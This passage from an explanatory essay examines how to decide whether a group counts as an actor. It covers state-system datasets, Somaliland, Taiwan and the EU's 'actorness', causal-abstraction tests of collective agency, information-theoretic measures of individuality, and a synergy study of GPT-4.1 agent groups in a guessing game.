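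The researchers also made exceptions in the other direction. They listed Outer Mongolia from 1921, although only the Soviet Union recognised it, because they judged it at least as independent as Panama or Nicaragua. They may have been right, but they were putting their own judgement ahead of the rule.

#### Where the lists disagree

The lists differ over whether a union creates a new actor. North and South Yemen united on 22 May 1990. According to the documentation of peacesciencer, a software package for merging such data, the Correlates of War list ends both states that day and begins a third. In Gleditsch and Ward's list, the North continues and only the South disappears. As with Moscow and its empire, people who agree on the facts can see either the birth of a new actor or the growth of an old one.

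They also disagree about Yugoslavia. The Correlates of War Project treats it as an enlarged Serbia, so it lists one state from 1878 to the present, with a gap during the Second World War. Gleditsch and Ward end Serbia in 1915, when its government fled an invasion, and start Yugoslavia as a new state in 1918. The Correlates of War Project keeps Serbia on its list through those years because, under another of its rules, a state survives the loss of its territory if its government keeps at least 100,000 soldiers fighting under its own command.

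Such choices affect findings about war. In *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, Gleditsch (2004) showed that changing the list of states changes which wars belong in the data. For example, Britain fought the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 against the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, which appear only on Gleditsch and Ward's list, so a researcher using the older list wouldn't classify the conflict as a war between states.

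The problem is much larger for the nineteenth century. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) argues that requiring missions with Britain and France left out whole regions whose states dealt mainly with one another. The first version of the dataset had 363 states. *States and their international relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) introduced the second, which has 482 for the years up to 2016. Griffiths (2025) says that most quantitative studies covering the nineteenth century draw on about a tenth of the states that then existed. Many of the missing states were in West Africa. Their neighbours treated them as actors, but the coding rule wrongly considered only missions with Britain and France.

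The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) extends the oldest list to the end of 2024. One copy of Gleditsch and Ward's data, *gw_system*, runs to the end of 2020. Compilers of competing lists wrote *Conceptualizing and Operationalizing the "Interstate System"* together (Gleditsch, Diehl and colleagues, including Butcher and Griffiths, 2025).

### Somalia, Somaliland and Taiwan

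Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991, after the Somali government collapsed. It has its own army, currency and courts, and in 2024 its president lost an election and handed over power. It lost the eastern town of Las Anod to local forces in 2023, but for more than thirty years it governed most of the territory it claimed, without recognition from any member of the United Nations.

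Somalia had no working national government for most of the 1990s but kept its seat at the United Nations. It still doesn't control Somaliland, and the armed group al-Shabaab has held much of the southern countryside for years. Somalia nevertheless won a two-year term on the Security Council beginning in January 2025. The Correlates of War rule accepts United Nations membership as sufficient, so it counts Somalia as a state and leaves out Somaliland.

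In December 2025, Israel became the first UN member to recognise Somaliland. Somaliland's army and courts hadn't changed, so its status stayed the same under the declaratory theory, but the recognition itself changed its status slightly under the constitutive theory. Somaliland lies across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, where the Houthi movement had been firing missiles at Israel, so Israel had an obvious reason to want a partner in the area, whatever it thought of Somaliland's government.

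Taiwan's government lost most of its recognition without losing control of the island. That government, the Republic of China, signed the United Nations Charter in 1945 and retreated to Taiwan when it lost the Chinese civil war. Kyris says that about half the members of the United Nations had switched recognition to the communist government in Beijing by the 1960s, and that more followed after Taiwan lost its seat in 1971. After Nauru switched in January 2024, twelve governments still recognised Taiwan. Taiwan remains on the Correlates of War list, whose rule for the period since 1920 accepts membership of the United Nations at any time in a state's existence. A researcher who relied on that rule alone would miss the later loss of recognition.

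Outsiders still treat Taiwan as an actor in many respects. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, and the United States sells it weapons and deals with it through a nominally private institute. Under Article 7 of the Montevideo Convention, any act that implies an intention to recognise a state amounts to recognition. Governments that trade with Taiwan are careful with titles, flags and office names to avoid implying such an intention. An observer who ignored the names and recorded only who negotiates with whom would have little doubt that Taiwan acts for itself.

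### Is the European Union an actor?

The European Union has 27 members, nearly all of which were recognised states long before they joined, and it doesn't claim to be a state. Asking whether it meets the Montevideo conditions is therefore not much use. In 1998, the political scientists Joseph Jupille and James Caporaso proposed four criteria for what scholars of the Union call "actorness":

- Recognition: others accept the group and deal with it.
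- Authority: it has the legal power to act on the matter in question.
- Autonomy: its institutions are distinct from other actors and can operate independently of them.
- Cohesion: it can form and express consistent policies.

"Autonomy" here means the group's autonomy, which often conflicts with that of its members, because the Union can gain autonomy when its members lose some.

A group can meet the criteria to different degrees. As with the autonomy of members, it makes sense to apply them issue by issue, because trade and foreign policy give very different results. *The EU as an Actor*, by Kratochvíl and Šimon, likewise distinguishes comprehensive recognition from recognition limited to particular issues.

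| | Trade | Foreign and defence policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Outsiders negotiate with the Union and sign agreements with it | Outsiders deal with both the Union and its larger members |
| Authority | Members have given the Union exclusive power over tariffs and trade agreements | Members keep their armies and most decisions |
| Autonomy | The Commission, the Union's executive, negotiates for all members | Its officials depend on governments for mandates and soldiers |
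| Cohesion | A large enough majority can bind the rest | Most decisions need unanimity |

#### Trade

In July 2025, the American president, Donald Trump, agreed the outline of a trade deal with the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The deal set a tariff of 15 per cent on most European goods. Trump didn't negotiate separate tariffs with the EU's 27 members, although some had much more to lose than others and he might have gained by dividing them.

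The same deal shows that outsiders can credit a group with more authority than it has. The Union promised that Europeans would buy $750 billion of American energy over about three years. The Commission had the power to deliver the tariff part of the deal, but it doesn't buy gas or oil and can't order companies to.

A trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur is stronger evidence of joint action, because the members disagreed about it. In January 2026, France, Poland, Austria, Ireland and Hungary voted against signing, and Belgium abstained. To block the agreement, they needed to represent more than 35 per cent of the Union's population, but together they represented less than a third. The Union signed a week later. The vote shows that the Union can commit members who object, but it is no evidence that the Union forms judgements as a unit, because this was an ordinary case of outvoting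 a minority and not a discursive dilemma. Four days after the signing, the European Parliament narrowly voted to ask the Union's highest court whether the agreement was lawful, so the Union's institutions could still delay what a majority of its governments had approved.

Outsiders sometimes test whether the members will stand together. In 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese", China blocked Lithuanian goods at its ports. China was singling out one member over trade, where the Union is supposed to act as a single party. The Union brought a case against China at the World Trade Organization on Lithuania's behalf, which would count as evidence under Axelrod's second test, but it later suspended the case and let it lapse.

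#### Foreign and defence policy

The Union's members disagree in public about recognition. Five of them, including Spain and Greece, refused to recognise Kosovo when most of the others did. In September 2025, France and Portugal recognised a Palestinian state while Germany and Italy did not, so the Union has no common position on whether one exists. Its members may still agree that the Palestinians have a right to a state, which Kyris notes many governments have long recognised without accepting that one exists.

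European Union members pool money for defence more readily than they pool soldiers. In May 2025, they agreed that the Union could borrow up to 150 billion euros and lend it to governments to buy weapons. Those governments choose the weapons, own them and decide whether to use them. The arrangement increases the Union's financial power, but it doesn't give an enemy any reason to expect 27 armies under one command.

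Members have also found ways round the need for unanimity. Sanctions against Russia must be renewed every six months, and any government can block the renewal. In December 2025, a majority used an emergency clause on economic policy to keep Russia's central-bank assets frozen without further renewals, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. Later that month, leaders agreed to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. The first decision is stronger evidence of a single actor because it bound the dissenters, whereas the second let them stand aside, as allies in an ordinary coalition might.

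#### Counting votes at the United Nations

Votes in the General Assembly allow a rough measurement of cohesion in foreign policy. Simon Hix and colleagues devised a suitable index for parties in the European Parliament. If *n* members vote and the largest camp (for, against or abstaining) has *m* of them, the index is

*A* = (*m* − (*n* − *m*)/2) / *n*.

It is 1 when all members vote the same way and 0 when they split into three equal camps. Its values for three votes on wars are as follows.

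| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022, condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 27 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| October 2023, calling for a truce in Gaza | 8 | 4 | 15 | 0.33 |
| February 2025, supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

These votes show the range, not the average. The index is also crude because it counts a split between supporters and abstainers as heavily as one between supporters and opponents.

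A high score doesn't show that the Union caused the agreement. In March 2022, 141 states voted for the resolution, including non-members such as Norway, Canada and Japan. European governments would probably have voted for it even if the Union had never existed. To find out what membership adds, a researcher needs to compare members with similar countries outside the Union, which is the null model that Axelrod's study lacked.

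Speeches are another source of evidence. Every autumn, governments address the General Assembly in its General Debate. Dasandi and Jankin Mikhaylov use these speeches to study members' preferences because governments don't coordinate them as they do votes. Hosli and Kantorowicz (2024) compared members' speeches from 1990 to 2019 with their voting. They expected the speeches to have stayed relatively far apart because national preferences still differ. If governments say different things but vote the same way, that is better evidence of collective action than if they agree in both. Something other than shared opinion must have brought the votes together, which might be a common decision or pressure from larger members.

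*International recognition of European Union "actorness"* analysed 8,481 of these speeches, from 1970 to 2020, using software to find sentences in which the Union does something. Sentences that treat the Union as an actor in this way became more common, but mainly in speeches by the Union's own members. Among other states, those near the Union or economically dependent on it were more likely to use such sentences, while great powers and illiberal governments systematically avoided them.

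Members' speeches can't count towards a test of whether outsiders recognise the Union, so the rise in recognition is less impressive than it looks. The great powers' silence is ambiguous too. The United States negotiates tariffs with the Union, whatever its presidents say at the United Nations, and a government that wants to deal with members one at a time has a reason not to talk about them as a unit. The Union's formal position at the United Nations is also mixed. In 2011 it obtained enhanced observer status in the General Assembly (Schwarzkopf, 2021, *The EU as a global negotiator*), which lets its officials speak there but leaves voting to the members.

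#### Leaving under Article 50

Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU treaties stop applying to a member two years after it gives notice that it is leaving, unless it and the Union agree on another date or all the members extend the deadline. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020.

Britain's departure is good evidence that the Union's control had limits. Nobody threatened Britain with force, as Lincoln's government had threatened the Confederacy, and nobody disputed its right to leave. But this doesn't show that the Union's control was weak while Britain was a member. Throughout that time, British courts applied Union law, and Britain brought no trade agreements of its own into force. The other 27 members negotiated Britain's exit through a single representative, Michel Barnier, although Ireland cared most about its border and others about fish or Gibraltar.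 British ministers visited European capitals seeking separate understandings and got very little.

Leaving was also difficult enough that members may stay even if they are unhappy. Northern Ireland still follows many of the Union's rules on goods, because the alternative was a customs border across the island. A member that dislikes a decision may obey it because leaving would be worse, much as a target in the tribute model weighs paying against fighting.

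Disobedience by a member that stays is therefore more informative than departure. In 2024, the Union's court fined Hungary 200 million euros for ignoring Union rules on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from funds it was due to receive. The Union could punish Hungary without its cooperation, but only because Hungary was still drawing on the common budget. Axelrod's first test doesn't account for lawful exit. Anyone applying it to a voluntary union should record all three responses (obeying, defying and leaving) and what the member would lose by each.

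### How recognition can help to make an actor

Outsiders' behaviour is most useful as evidence when they stand to lose something by it. Israel gave up little by recognising Somaliland and may have gained a partner, and Serbia's lobbying shows that recognition can be worth bargaining over. Accepting one signature as binding on every member is harder to fake, because a government that does so will lose money if the members go their own way, and so has reason to check first whether they will. The same applies to threats. A state that punishes every member for what one of them did is probably relying on the members to restrain one another.

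But even when outsiders are sincere, their recognition gives a government access to treaties and seats in international organisations, which it can use to strengthen its hold at home. Ryngaert and Sobrie describe a middle position between the two theories, in which recognition doesn't create a state but makes an existing claim more effective. Finck treats the making of a state as a process in which would-be governments build up their control and campaign for recognition at the same time. A group can then pass a test for recognition partly because outsiders have already acted as if it would.

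How much recognition matters may depend on how much contact states have. Griffiths and McCall (2026), in *The State Made the System and the System Made the State*, studied historical state systems and the network of relations in the modern one. Where states had little contact, rulers had less need for others' acceptance. As contact increased, states developed practices for admitting newcomers, and existing members increasingly decided who could be a state. This would explain why the Montevideo Convention's statement that states exist independently of recognition fits the world of 1800 better than the present one.

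Withholding recognition can also help create an actor. The peace treaty of 1783, in which Britain accepted American independence, named the thirteen states one by one. When American envoys sought a commercial treaty two years later, the British ambassador in Paris asked whether their authority came only from Congress or also from the separate states. The question was fair because Congress couldn't make the states keep their promises. Britain therefore saw little reason to make concessions to Congress, and its restrictions on American shipping became one of the arguments for a stronger government. The constitution that took effect in 1789 gave Congress power over foreign commerce, and Britain sent its first minister to the United States in 1791.

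## Can a group be called an actor when treating it as one predicts what it does?

The British ambassador who asked whose authority the American envoys carried needed to know whether he could reliably predict what thirteen states would do from a promise by Congress. Jørgensen and colleagues use this kind of prediction as a test. They call a group a collective agent if a model that replaces the group with one rational agent correctly predicts what the group does, even after someone interferes with it. The members don't have to share an intention, and the group doesn't need the coherent judgements that List and Pettit looked for. This is close to Dennett's view of agents, but it adds an exact condition for when the prediction succeeds.

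It matters whether a model still predicts well when a researcher interferes with the group, because even a wrong model can easily have a good record of past predictions. For example, a model with a single commander would fit two villages that respond separately to the same raiders. It would fail if a researcher hid the next raid from one village, because only the other would respond.

### Causal games and causal abstraction

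A causal model lists the variables in a system and gives each one a rule for how it depends on the others. An intervention replaces one of these rules and leaves the rest unchanged. In a causal game, some of the variables are decisions, and each decision-maker has a utility, a number for how much it values each outcome.

Jørgensen and colleagues also treat the rules themselves as variables. A policy is the rule behind a decision, such as "post guards whenever there is smoke on the horizon". A decision-maker is an agent if, however the other rules are set, it adopts a policy that gives it the highest expected utility available. Game theorists call this playing a best response.

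To guard against descriptions that fit anything, the paper also defines a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs in at least two settings of the other rules. A village that posts guards when it sees smoke acts differently on different days but follows one policy, so different actions aren't enough. If the raiders stop lighting fires, a village that wants to limit its losses will adopt a new policy, while an automatic smoke alarm will keep responding to smoke.

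Causal abstraction connects a detailed model to a simpler one that still predicts correctly what interventions on the detailed system will do. Suppose three allied villages each decide how many soldiers to send, and a neighbour cares only about the total. The detailed model has three decisions and the simple model has one, made by the alliance. A translation τ turns detailed values into simple ones, here by adding up the soldiers. Another translation, ω, turns interventions on the villages into interventions on the alliance, so a failed harvest in one village might become a 10 per cent cut in the alliance's resources. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *y* that ω can translate,

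*P*(τ(*V*) after *y*) = *P*(*W* after ω(*y*)),

where *V* stands for the detailed variables, *W* for the simple ones and *P* for their probabilities. In other words, the neighbour should get the same forecast from the alliance model as from working out what each village will do and adding up the results. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the simple model also corresponds to some intervention on the villages.

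### Shared aims and separate lives

A group whose members want exactly the same thing can fail this test. In an example from the paper's appendix, two agents share one utility and each choose between two options. They might be two villages deciding where to assemble their soldiers. Both get 2 if they meet at the bridge, 1 if they meet at the ford, and 0 if they go to different places. Meeting at the ford is stable, because a village that went to the bridge alone would get nothing. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the bridge, so treating the villages as one agent gives the wrong prediction whenever they meet at the ford.

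The same villages pass if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then go to the bridge, so whether they form a collective agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

Members who have nothing to do with each other meet the definition much more easily. Suppose two farmers on separate islands each plant whatever earns them the most. A single agent maximising their combined income would plant the same crops, and would still do so however prices changed. Its policy isn't trivial, because it responds to prices. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast a collective agent with "a random assortment of individuals pursuing independent courses of action", but their definition doesn't rule out these two farmers.

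For the same reason, a crowd leaving a burning building oddly passes the test if the exits are so wide that nobody gets in anyone's way. A single agent who wanted everybody out would move the people just as they move themselves. The crowd fails only when it jams in the doorway, since a single agent would have sent people through in turn. To exclude crowds that pass this way, an analyst has to ask whether the one-agent model predicts anything that separate models of the members don't. Tests for synergy are similar. They look for information about the future that several parts carry jointly and no single part carries.

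### The actor and the critic

Another example is the actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. One component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it takes, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate its estimate is. Neither component is optimising for the reward itself, but the whole system seems to be.

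In the one-step version, the actor has two actions, each of which leads to one of two states with some probability. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 with probability 0.7. State 0 brings a reward with probability 0.1, and state 1 with probability 0.9. An accurate critic estimates the chance of reward as 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 for action 0 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If a researcher swaps the rewards of the two states, the estimates become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximized its chance of reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for all probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part system.

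This solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world, although the system they form clearly does influence it. Zachary Kenton and others had suggested in 2023 treating the pair as one agent, which would have such an incentive, but they didn't show when this is justified.

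The proof covers only interventions that the one-agent model can represent, and that model has no critic. If someone tampers with the critic so that it rates the worse action higher, the actor will take the worse action, but the definition leaves this intervention out of the comparison because ω does not translate it. A political observer would face the same problem with a government that looks like a single rational actor until a foreign power bribes its intelligence service.

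### When members' rules never change

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules some collective agents out. Suppose a high-level model is a strong abstraction of a group, and two further conditions hold:

- Every member's rule stays the same whatever happens to the other rules in the system.
- The translation keeps distinct everything that the group's decision responds to.

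The group is then not a non-trivial agent in that model, because any change in the group's surroundings in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one that doesn't change the members' rules. The members therefore respond to what they see exactly as before. Since the translation hasn't merged any of the things they see, the group's policy stays the same too.

An example shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose ten villages each call up soldiers if and only if more than 100 raiders arrive, and the analyst records whether raiders came but not how many. If the raiding bands grow from 50 men to 200, the villages will start calling up soldiers. Without the numbers, this will look like a new policy of fighting raiders, although the villages' rules haven't changed.

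The result is useful for simulations of simple rule-followers, but applying it takes care. The actors in Axelrod's tribute model always fight when fighting costs less than paying tribute. If a researcher doubled the damage that fights cause and the actors took this into account, they would fight in fewer situations. This counts as a new policy if the damage rate is one of the rules of their world, but not if it is something they observe.

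The tribute model's clusters also don't behave like a single agent protecting its total wealth, since a member with a strong ally sometimes fights even when it and the ally would together lose less if it paid the tribute.

### Five countries vote on pollution

To try the approach on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

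*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the total for all five. The first term is the citizen's gain from local pollution, the second makes further pollution less and less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from the world total. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens. The researchers intervened by lowering *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the new equilibrium among all the voters.

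They then replaced each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility has the same form, *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². A country that takes the others' pollution as given does best when *A* − 2*Bq* − 2*DQ* = 0, which gives

*q* = ½(*A*/*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Adding this up over all the countries gives the total:

*Q* = ½ Σ(*A*/*B*) / (1 + Σ(*D*/*B*)).

Suppose only two countries exist, each with *A*/*B* = 12 and *D*/*B* = 0.5. Total pollution is ½ × 24 / (1 + 1) = 6, or 3 each. If a campaign in the first country lowers its *A*/*B* to 8, the total falls to ½ × 20 / 2 = 5, of which the first country produces 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the second 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. The second country pollutes more because the first has cut back, even though its own citizens' preferences haven't changed. A model of countries as agents is useful because it predicts such reactions.

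The researchers estimated each country's *D*/*B* from how it reacted when they intervened only abroad. They then trained a neural network to translate the interventions on all the citizens into a value of *A*/*B* for each country. They trained it on 1,000 sets of interventions and tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before any intervention.

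They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting their best choice, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it picks the median of the levels its citizens want. Under the random dictator rule, it picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The errors below are each country's average error in pollution, summed over the five countries.

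| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0 per cent |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6 per cent |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3 per cent |

The VCG figure is built in, because when a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, that sum already has the form of the country's utility, with *A*, *B* and *D* equal to the citizens' totals. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the country model is exact in this case, which they use as a simple benchmark. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

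Median voting is more informative, because no such formula guarantees that the country model will fit. The citizens' interests aren't aligned, since some want much more pollution than others, but the country's behaviour is still nearly as predictable as under VCG. Together with the example of the two villages stuck at the ford, this shows that aligned interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test.

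### Would a dictatorship pass?

The random dictator rule failed because a lottery chose the dictator, not because one person decided for everybody. The network received the interventions on citizens but not the names of the dictators, so even a perfect network couldn't have predicted which citizen's wishes would prevail.

Jørgensen and colleagues' formulas imply that their model would exactly fit a country with a fixed dictator, though they don't test this case. If the same citizen always decides, the country's utility is that citizen's utility, which has the form the model requires. The analyst only has to set *A*, *B* and *D* to the dictator's own *a*, *b* and *d*. The model would be just as accurate if all the other citizens were in prison. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show whether the citizens decide together or one of them dominates the rest.

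After checking that a country behaves like an agent, an analyst can use the translation between the levels to count how many members' preferences affect the country's parameters, and by how much. Under VCG voting, for example, lowering any citizen's *a* lowers the country's *A* by the same amount, but under a fixed dictator, intervening on anyone else has no effect on the country.

The difference may not matter to outsiders such as a dictatorship's neighbours, who want to know what it will do and can use the model to predict that. It matters more for deciding whether a new actor has formed. The dictator was already an actor before taking over the country, as Moscow was before it had an empire, so even a model that fits perfectly can't show whether there is now a new actor.

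### Translations that fit anything

The freedom to fit the translation is a more serious weakness. Once the researchers have fixed *D*/*B* for each country, any set of pollution levels whatever is an equilibrium of the country model for some values of *A*/*B*. Rearranging the formula for *q* gives them directly:

*A*/*B* = 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*).

Suppose the first country in the two-country example had cut its pollution to 1.5, but the second had stayed at 3 instead of rising to 3.5. The total would be 4.5, and the formula would give *A*/*B* = 7.5 for the first country and 10.5 for the second. The country model would fit perfectly, but only if the second country's preferences had changed, even though the campaign took place entirely in the first.

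The network could make this kind of adjustment because it set each country's parameter using the interventions on every citizen in the world. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn how pollution under VCG and median voting depends on preferences, but it is weaker evidence that the countries behave like agents. It would be useful to compare this network with one that predicts pollution directly, without modeling countries as agents. If the second network did equally well, treating countries as agents would not have improved the forecasts.

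Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same problem in research that uses causal abstraction to show that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complicated as the researcher likes. In one experiment, they fitted translations between language models with random, untrained weights and an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, and the match under intervention was perfect.

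The remedy is to restrict the translation before looking at the results. For countries, a natural restriction is to let each country's parameters depend only on its own citizens. In the example, the second country's *A*/*B* would have to stay at 12 and the model would predict 3.5, so the observed 3 would be evidence against the model. Sutter and colleagues warn that there is no principled way to choose between a simple translation that fits less well and a complicated one that fits better, so the analyst has to defend the choice.

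### Two rivals as one agent

The researchers also chose the form of the utility function and how to group citizens into countries. If the analyst may choose the utility function freely, prediction can't even establish whether there are two actors or one.

In the two-country example, *B* = 1, *A* = 12 and *D* = 0.5 for each country. A single agent that cared about both populations would count the total harm to both, *Q*², and would pollute 2 in each country, or 4 in total. The countries actually pollute 6, so the one-agent model fails. It should fail here, because each country ignores the harm it does to the other.

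But now suppose the analyst gives the single agent a stranger aim, in which it counts only half of the harm. Its utility is

*A*₁*q*₁ + *A*₂*q*₂ − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − ½*Q*².

This agent pollutes 3 in each country. When the first country's *A* falls to 8, it pollutes 1.5 and 3.5, as the two separate countries do, and the match holds for every other change in *A*₁ and *A*₂. The predictive test therefore counts two rivals as a collective agent, because the analyst found an aim that reproduces their failure to cooperate. To avoid this, the analyst could fix the group's aim in advance, for example as the sum of its members' utilities, and accept the result if the group fails the test. But some groups that have aims of their own will then fail the test too.

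The models in the paper are also hard to use for studying how actors form, because they describe equilibria, in which everyone has already adapted to everyone else. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that such models don't naturally cover learning or strategies that cycle. An analyst can use them to compare a population before and after a merger but not, for the most part, to study the years in between.

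### Finding the boundary without being told it

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) try to find the group instead of assuming it. They imagine visitors to another planet who know almost nothing about its life forms and must work out from measurements what the individuals are. They propose that an individual is a set of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. The observer divides all the variables into a system *S* and an environment *E* and calculates three quantities, where *I* is the information, in bits, that one thing gives about another.

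| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal individuality | *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁ ; *S*ₙ) | How well the system's present state predicts its next one |
| Colonial individuality | *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁ ; *S*ₙ given *E*ₙ) | How much the system's state adds once the observer knows the environment |
| Environmental determination | *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁ ; *E*ₙ given *S*ₙ) | How much the environment adds once the observer knows the system |

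The second quantity is close to the measure of autonomy that Bertschinger helped develop earlier. The new step is to move one variable at a time from the environment to the system and recalculate. If individuality rises and environmental determination falls, the variable probably belongs in the system.

Suppose two villages each attack or stay home every year, and each does what the other did the year before. Their first choices are random, and an observer has records from many such pairs. One village's present choice doesn't help predict its next one, so its organismal individuality is 0 bits. The other village's present choice fully determines it, so its environmental determination is 1 bit. If the observer treats the two villages as a single unit, their present choices together fully predict their next ones. Individuality rises to 2 bits, and environmental determination falls to 0.

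Now compare two villages that have never met, each of which repeats its own first choice for ever.

| | One village alone | The pair | The pair, per village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Each repeats itself | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The pairs have the same total, but taking villages together yields a gain per village only when they copy each other. This comparison also addresses the case of the two farmers on their islands, who count as a collective agent under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition.

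Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure of individuality ever falls when the system grows, so without a penalty on size the method would always favour the largest group and couldn't find an exact boundary. They don't choose a penalty or offer an algorithm for searching the possible boundaries. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that *n* variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. With one variable for each of Axelrod's ten actors, there are 1,022 ways, and for 1,000 voters the number has 302 digits.

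In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to simulated ecosystems in which species reproduce, mutate, and help or harm one another. No rule in the simulation mentions groups of species. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate, calculated organismal individuality for many sets of one to fifteen species, and divided each score by the number of species in the set. At low mutation rates, sets of three to nine species scored higher on average than single species. Just below the rate at which no stable populations survive, single species scored highest.

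A null model in which all species affected one another equally showed no such organisation in sets of more than two. This makes it more likely that the pattern of helping and harming produced the groups. But the published scores are averages over many sets of each size, so they show roughly how large the units are but not which species belong to each one. Dividing by the number of species is also only one possible penalty, and another might favour a different size.

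Even a perfectly drawn boundary doesn't show that the thing inside it is an actor. A clock's current state predicts its later states extremely well, but a clock has no aims. Krakauer and colleagues' measures are better suited to finding candidate groups, which an analyst can then test for aims with a method like that of Jørgensen and colleagues.

The measures also use only records of what happened, not interventions. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, adds interventions and proves that systems with identical histories can contain different individuals. He works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Two exact copies of a pattern score the same on any measure of their contents, but a disturbance to one copy may never reach the other, in which case he counts them as two individuals.

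His method can also follow individuals that divide or merge, as states do. He reads Krakauer and colleagues as comparing the same fixed variables at each step, which leaves them no way to represent one system becoming two. In his account, two individuals fuse when a disturbance to either begins to spread to the other, and he can date the fusion once he has set a threshold for how much must spread. An observer could look for a similar date when two countries unite. But the threshold would have to be high, because trade and lending also spread disturbances. A bank failure in one country can ruin firms in another without giving either government any say over the other's policy.

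## Do groups of language-model agents pass any of the tests?

A disturbance that spreads from one country to another shows that the two are connected, but not that they do anything together that neither does alone. Some researchers look for such joint behavior in groups of AI agents by measuring synergy, the information that the parts of a group carry together but not separately.

### Synergy and the exclusive-or

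Suppose two villages each toss a coin every evening to decide whether to light a beacon. A smuggler's ship lands the next day if exactly one beacon is lit, a rule logicians call "exclusive or".

| First beacon | Second beacon | Ship lands |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | Lit | No |
| Lit | Dark | Yes |
| Dark | Lit | Yes |
| Dark | Dark | No |

A customs officer who sees only the first beacon learns nothing about the ship, because it lands half the time whether or not that beacon is lit. An officer who sees both beacons knows whether the ship will land. Each beacon alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the landing, while the pair carries 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

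Now suppose the villages share one coin toss and the ship lands whenever the beacons are lit. The pair still carries 1 bit, but either beacon would be enough, so the information is redundant. If the villages go back to tossing separate coins and the ship lands whenever the first beacon is lit, the bit is unique to the first village. In general, the information that two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ carry about a target *T* divides into four parts:

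*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂ ; *T*) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy.

The beacons also show why synergy isn't enough to make a group an actor. The two villages ignore each other, and all the synergy comes from the captain's rule. A group can score high on synergy because of how its surroundings combine the members' acts, even if the members don't coordinate.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used synergy to test whether a set of agents is more than a collection of individuals. He had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see one another's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

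The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 173 and everyone starts in the middle of the range, at 25. The total is 250, which is too high. Everyone drops to 12, and the total of 120 is too low. They keep halving the range until they reach 17, which gives 170, and 18, which gives 180. As long as they all choose the same number, they can only alternate between the two. To reach 173, three agents have to choose 18 while seven choose 17.

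Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game, listed the agent's earlier guesses and the feedback, and recommended halving the range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust so as to "complement the group".

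For the analysis, he replaced each guess with its difference from an equal share of the target. With a target of 173, an equal share is 17.3, so a guess of 18 becomes 0.7. The sum of the ten differences is the group's error. He then sorted both the guesses and the errors into "high" and "low", so that each carried at most 1 bit of information.

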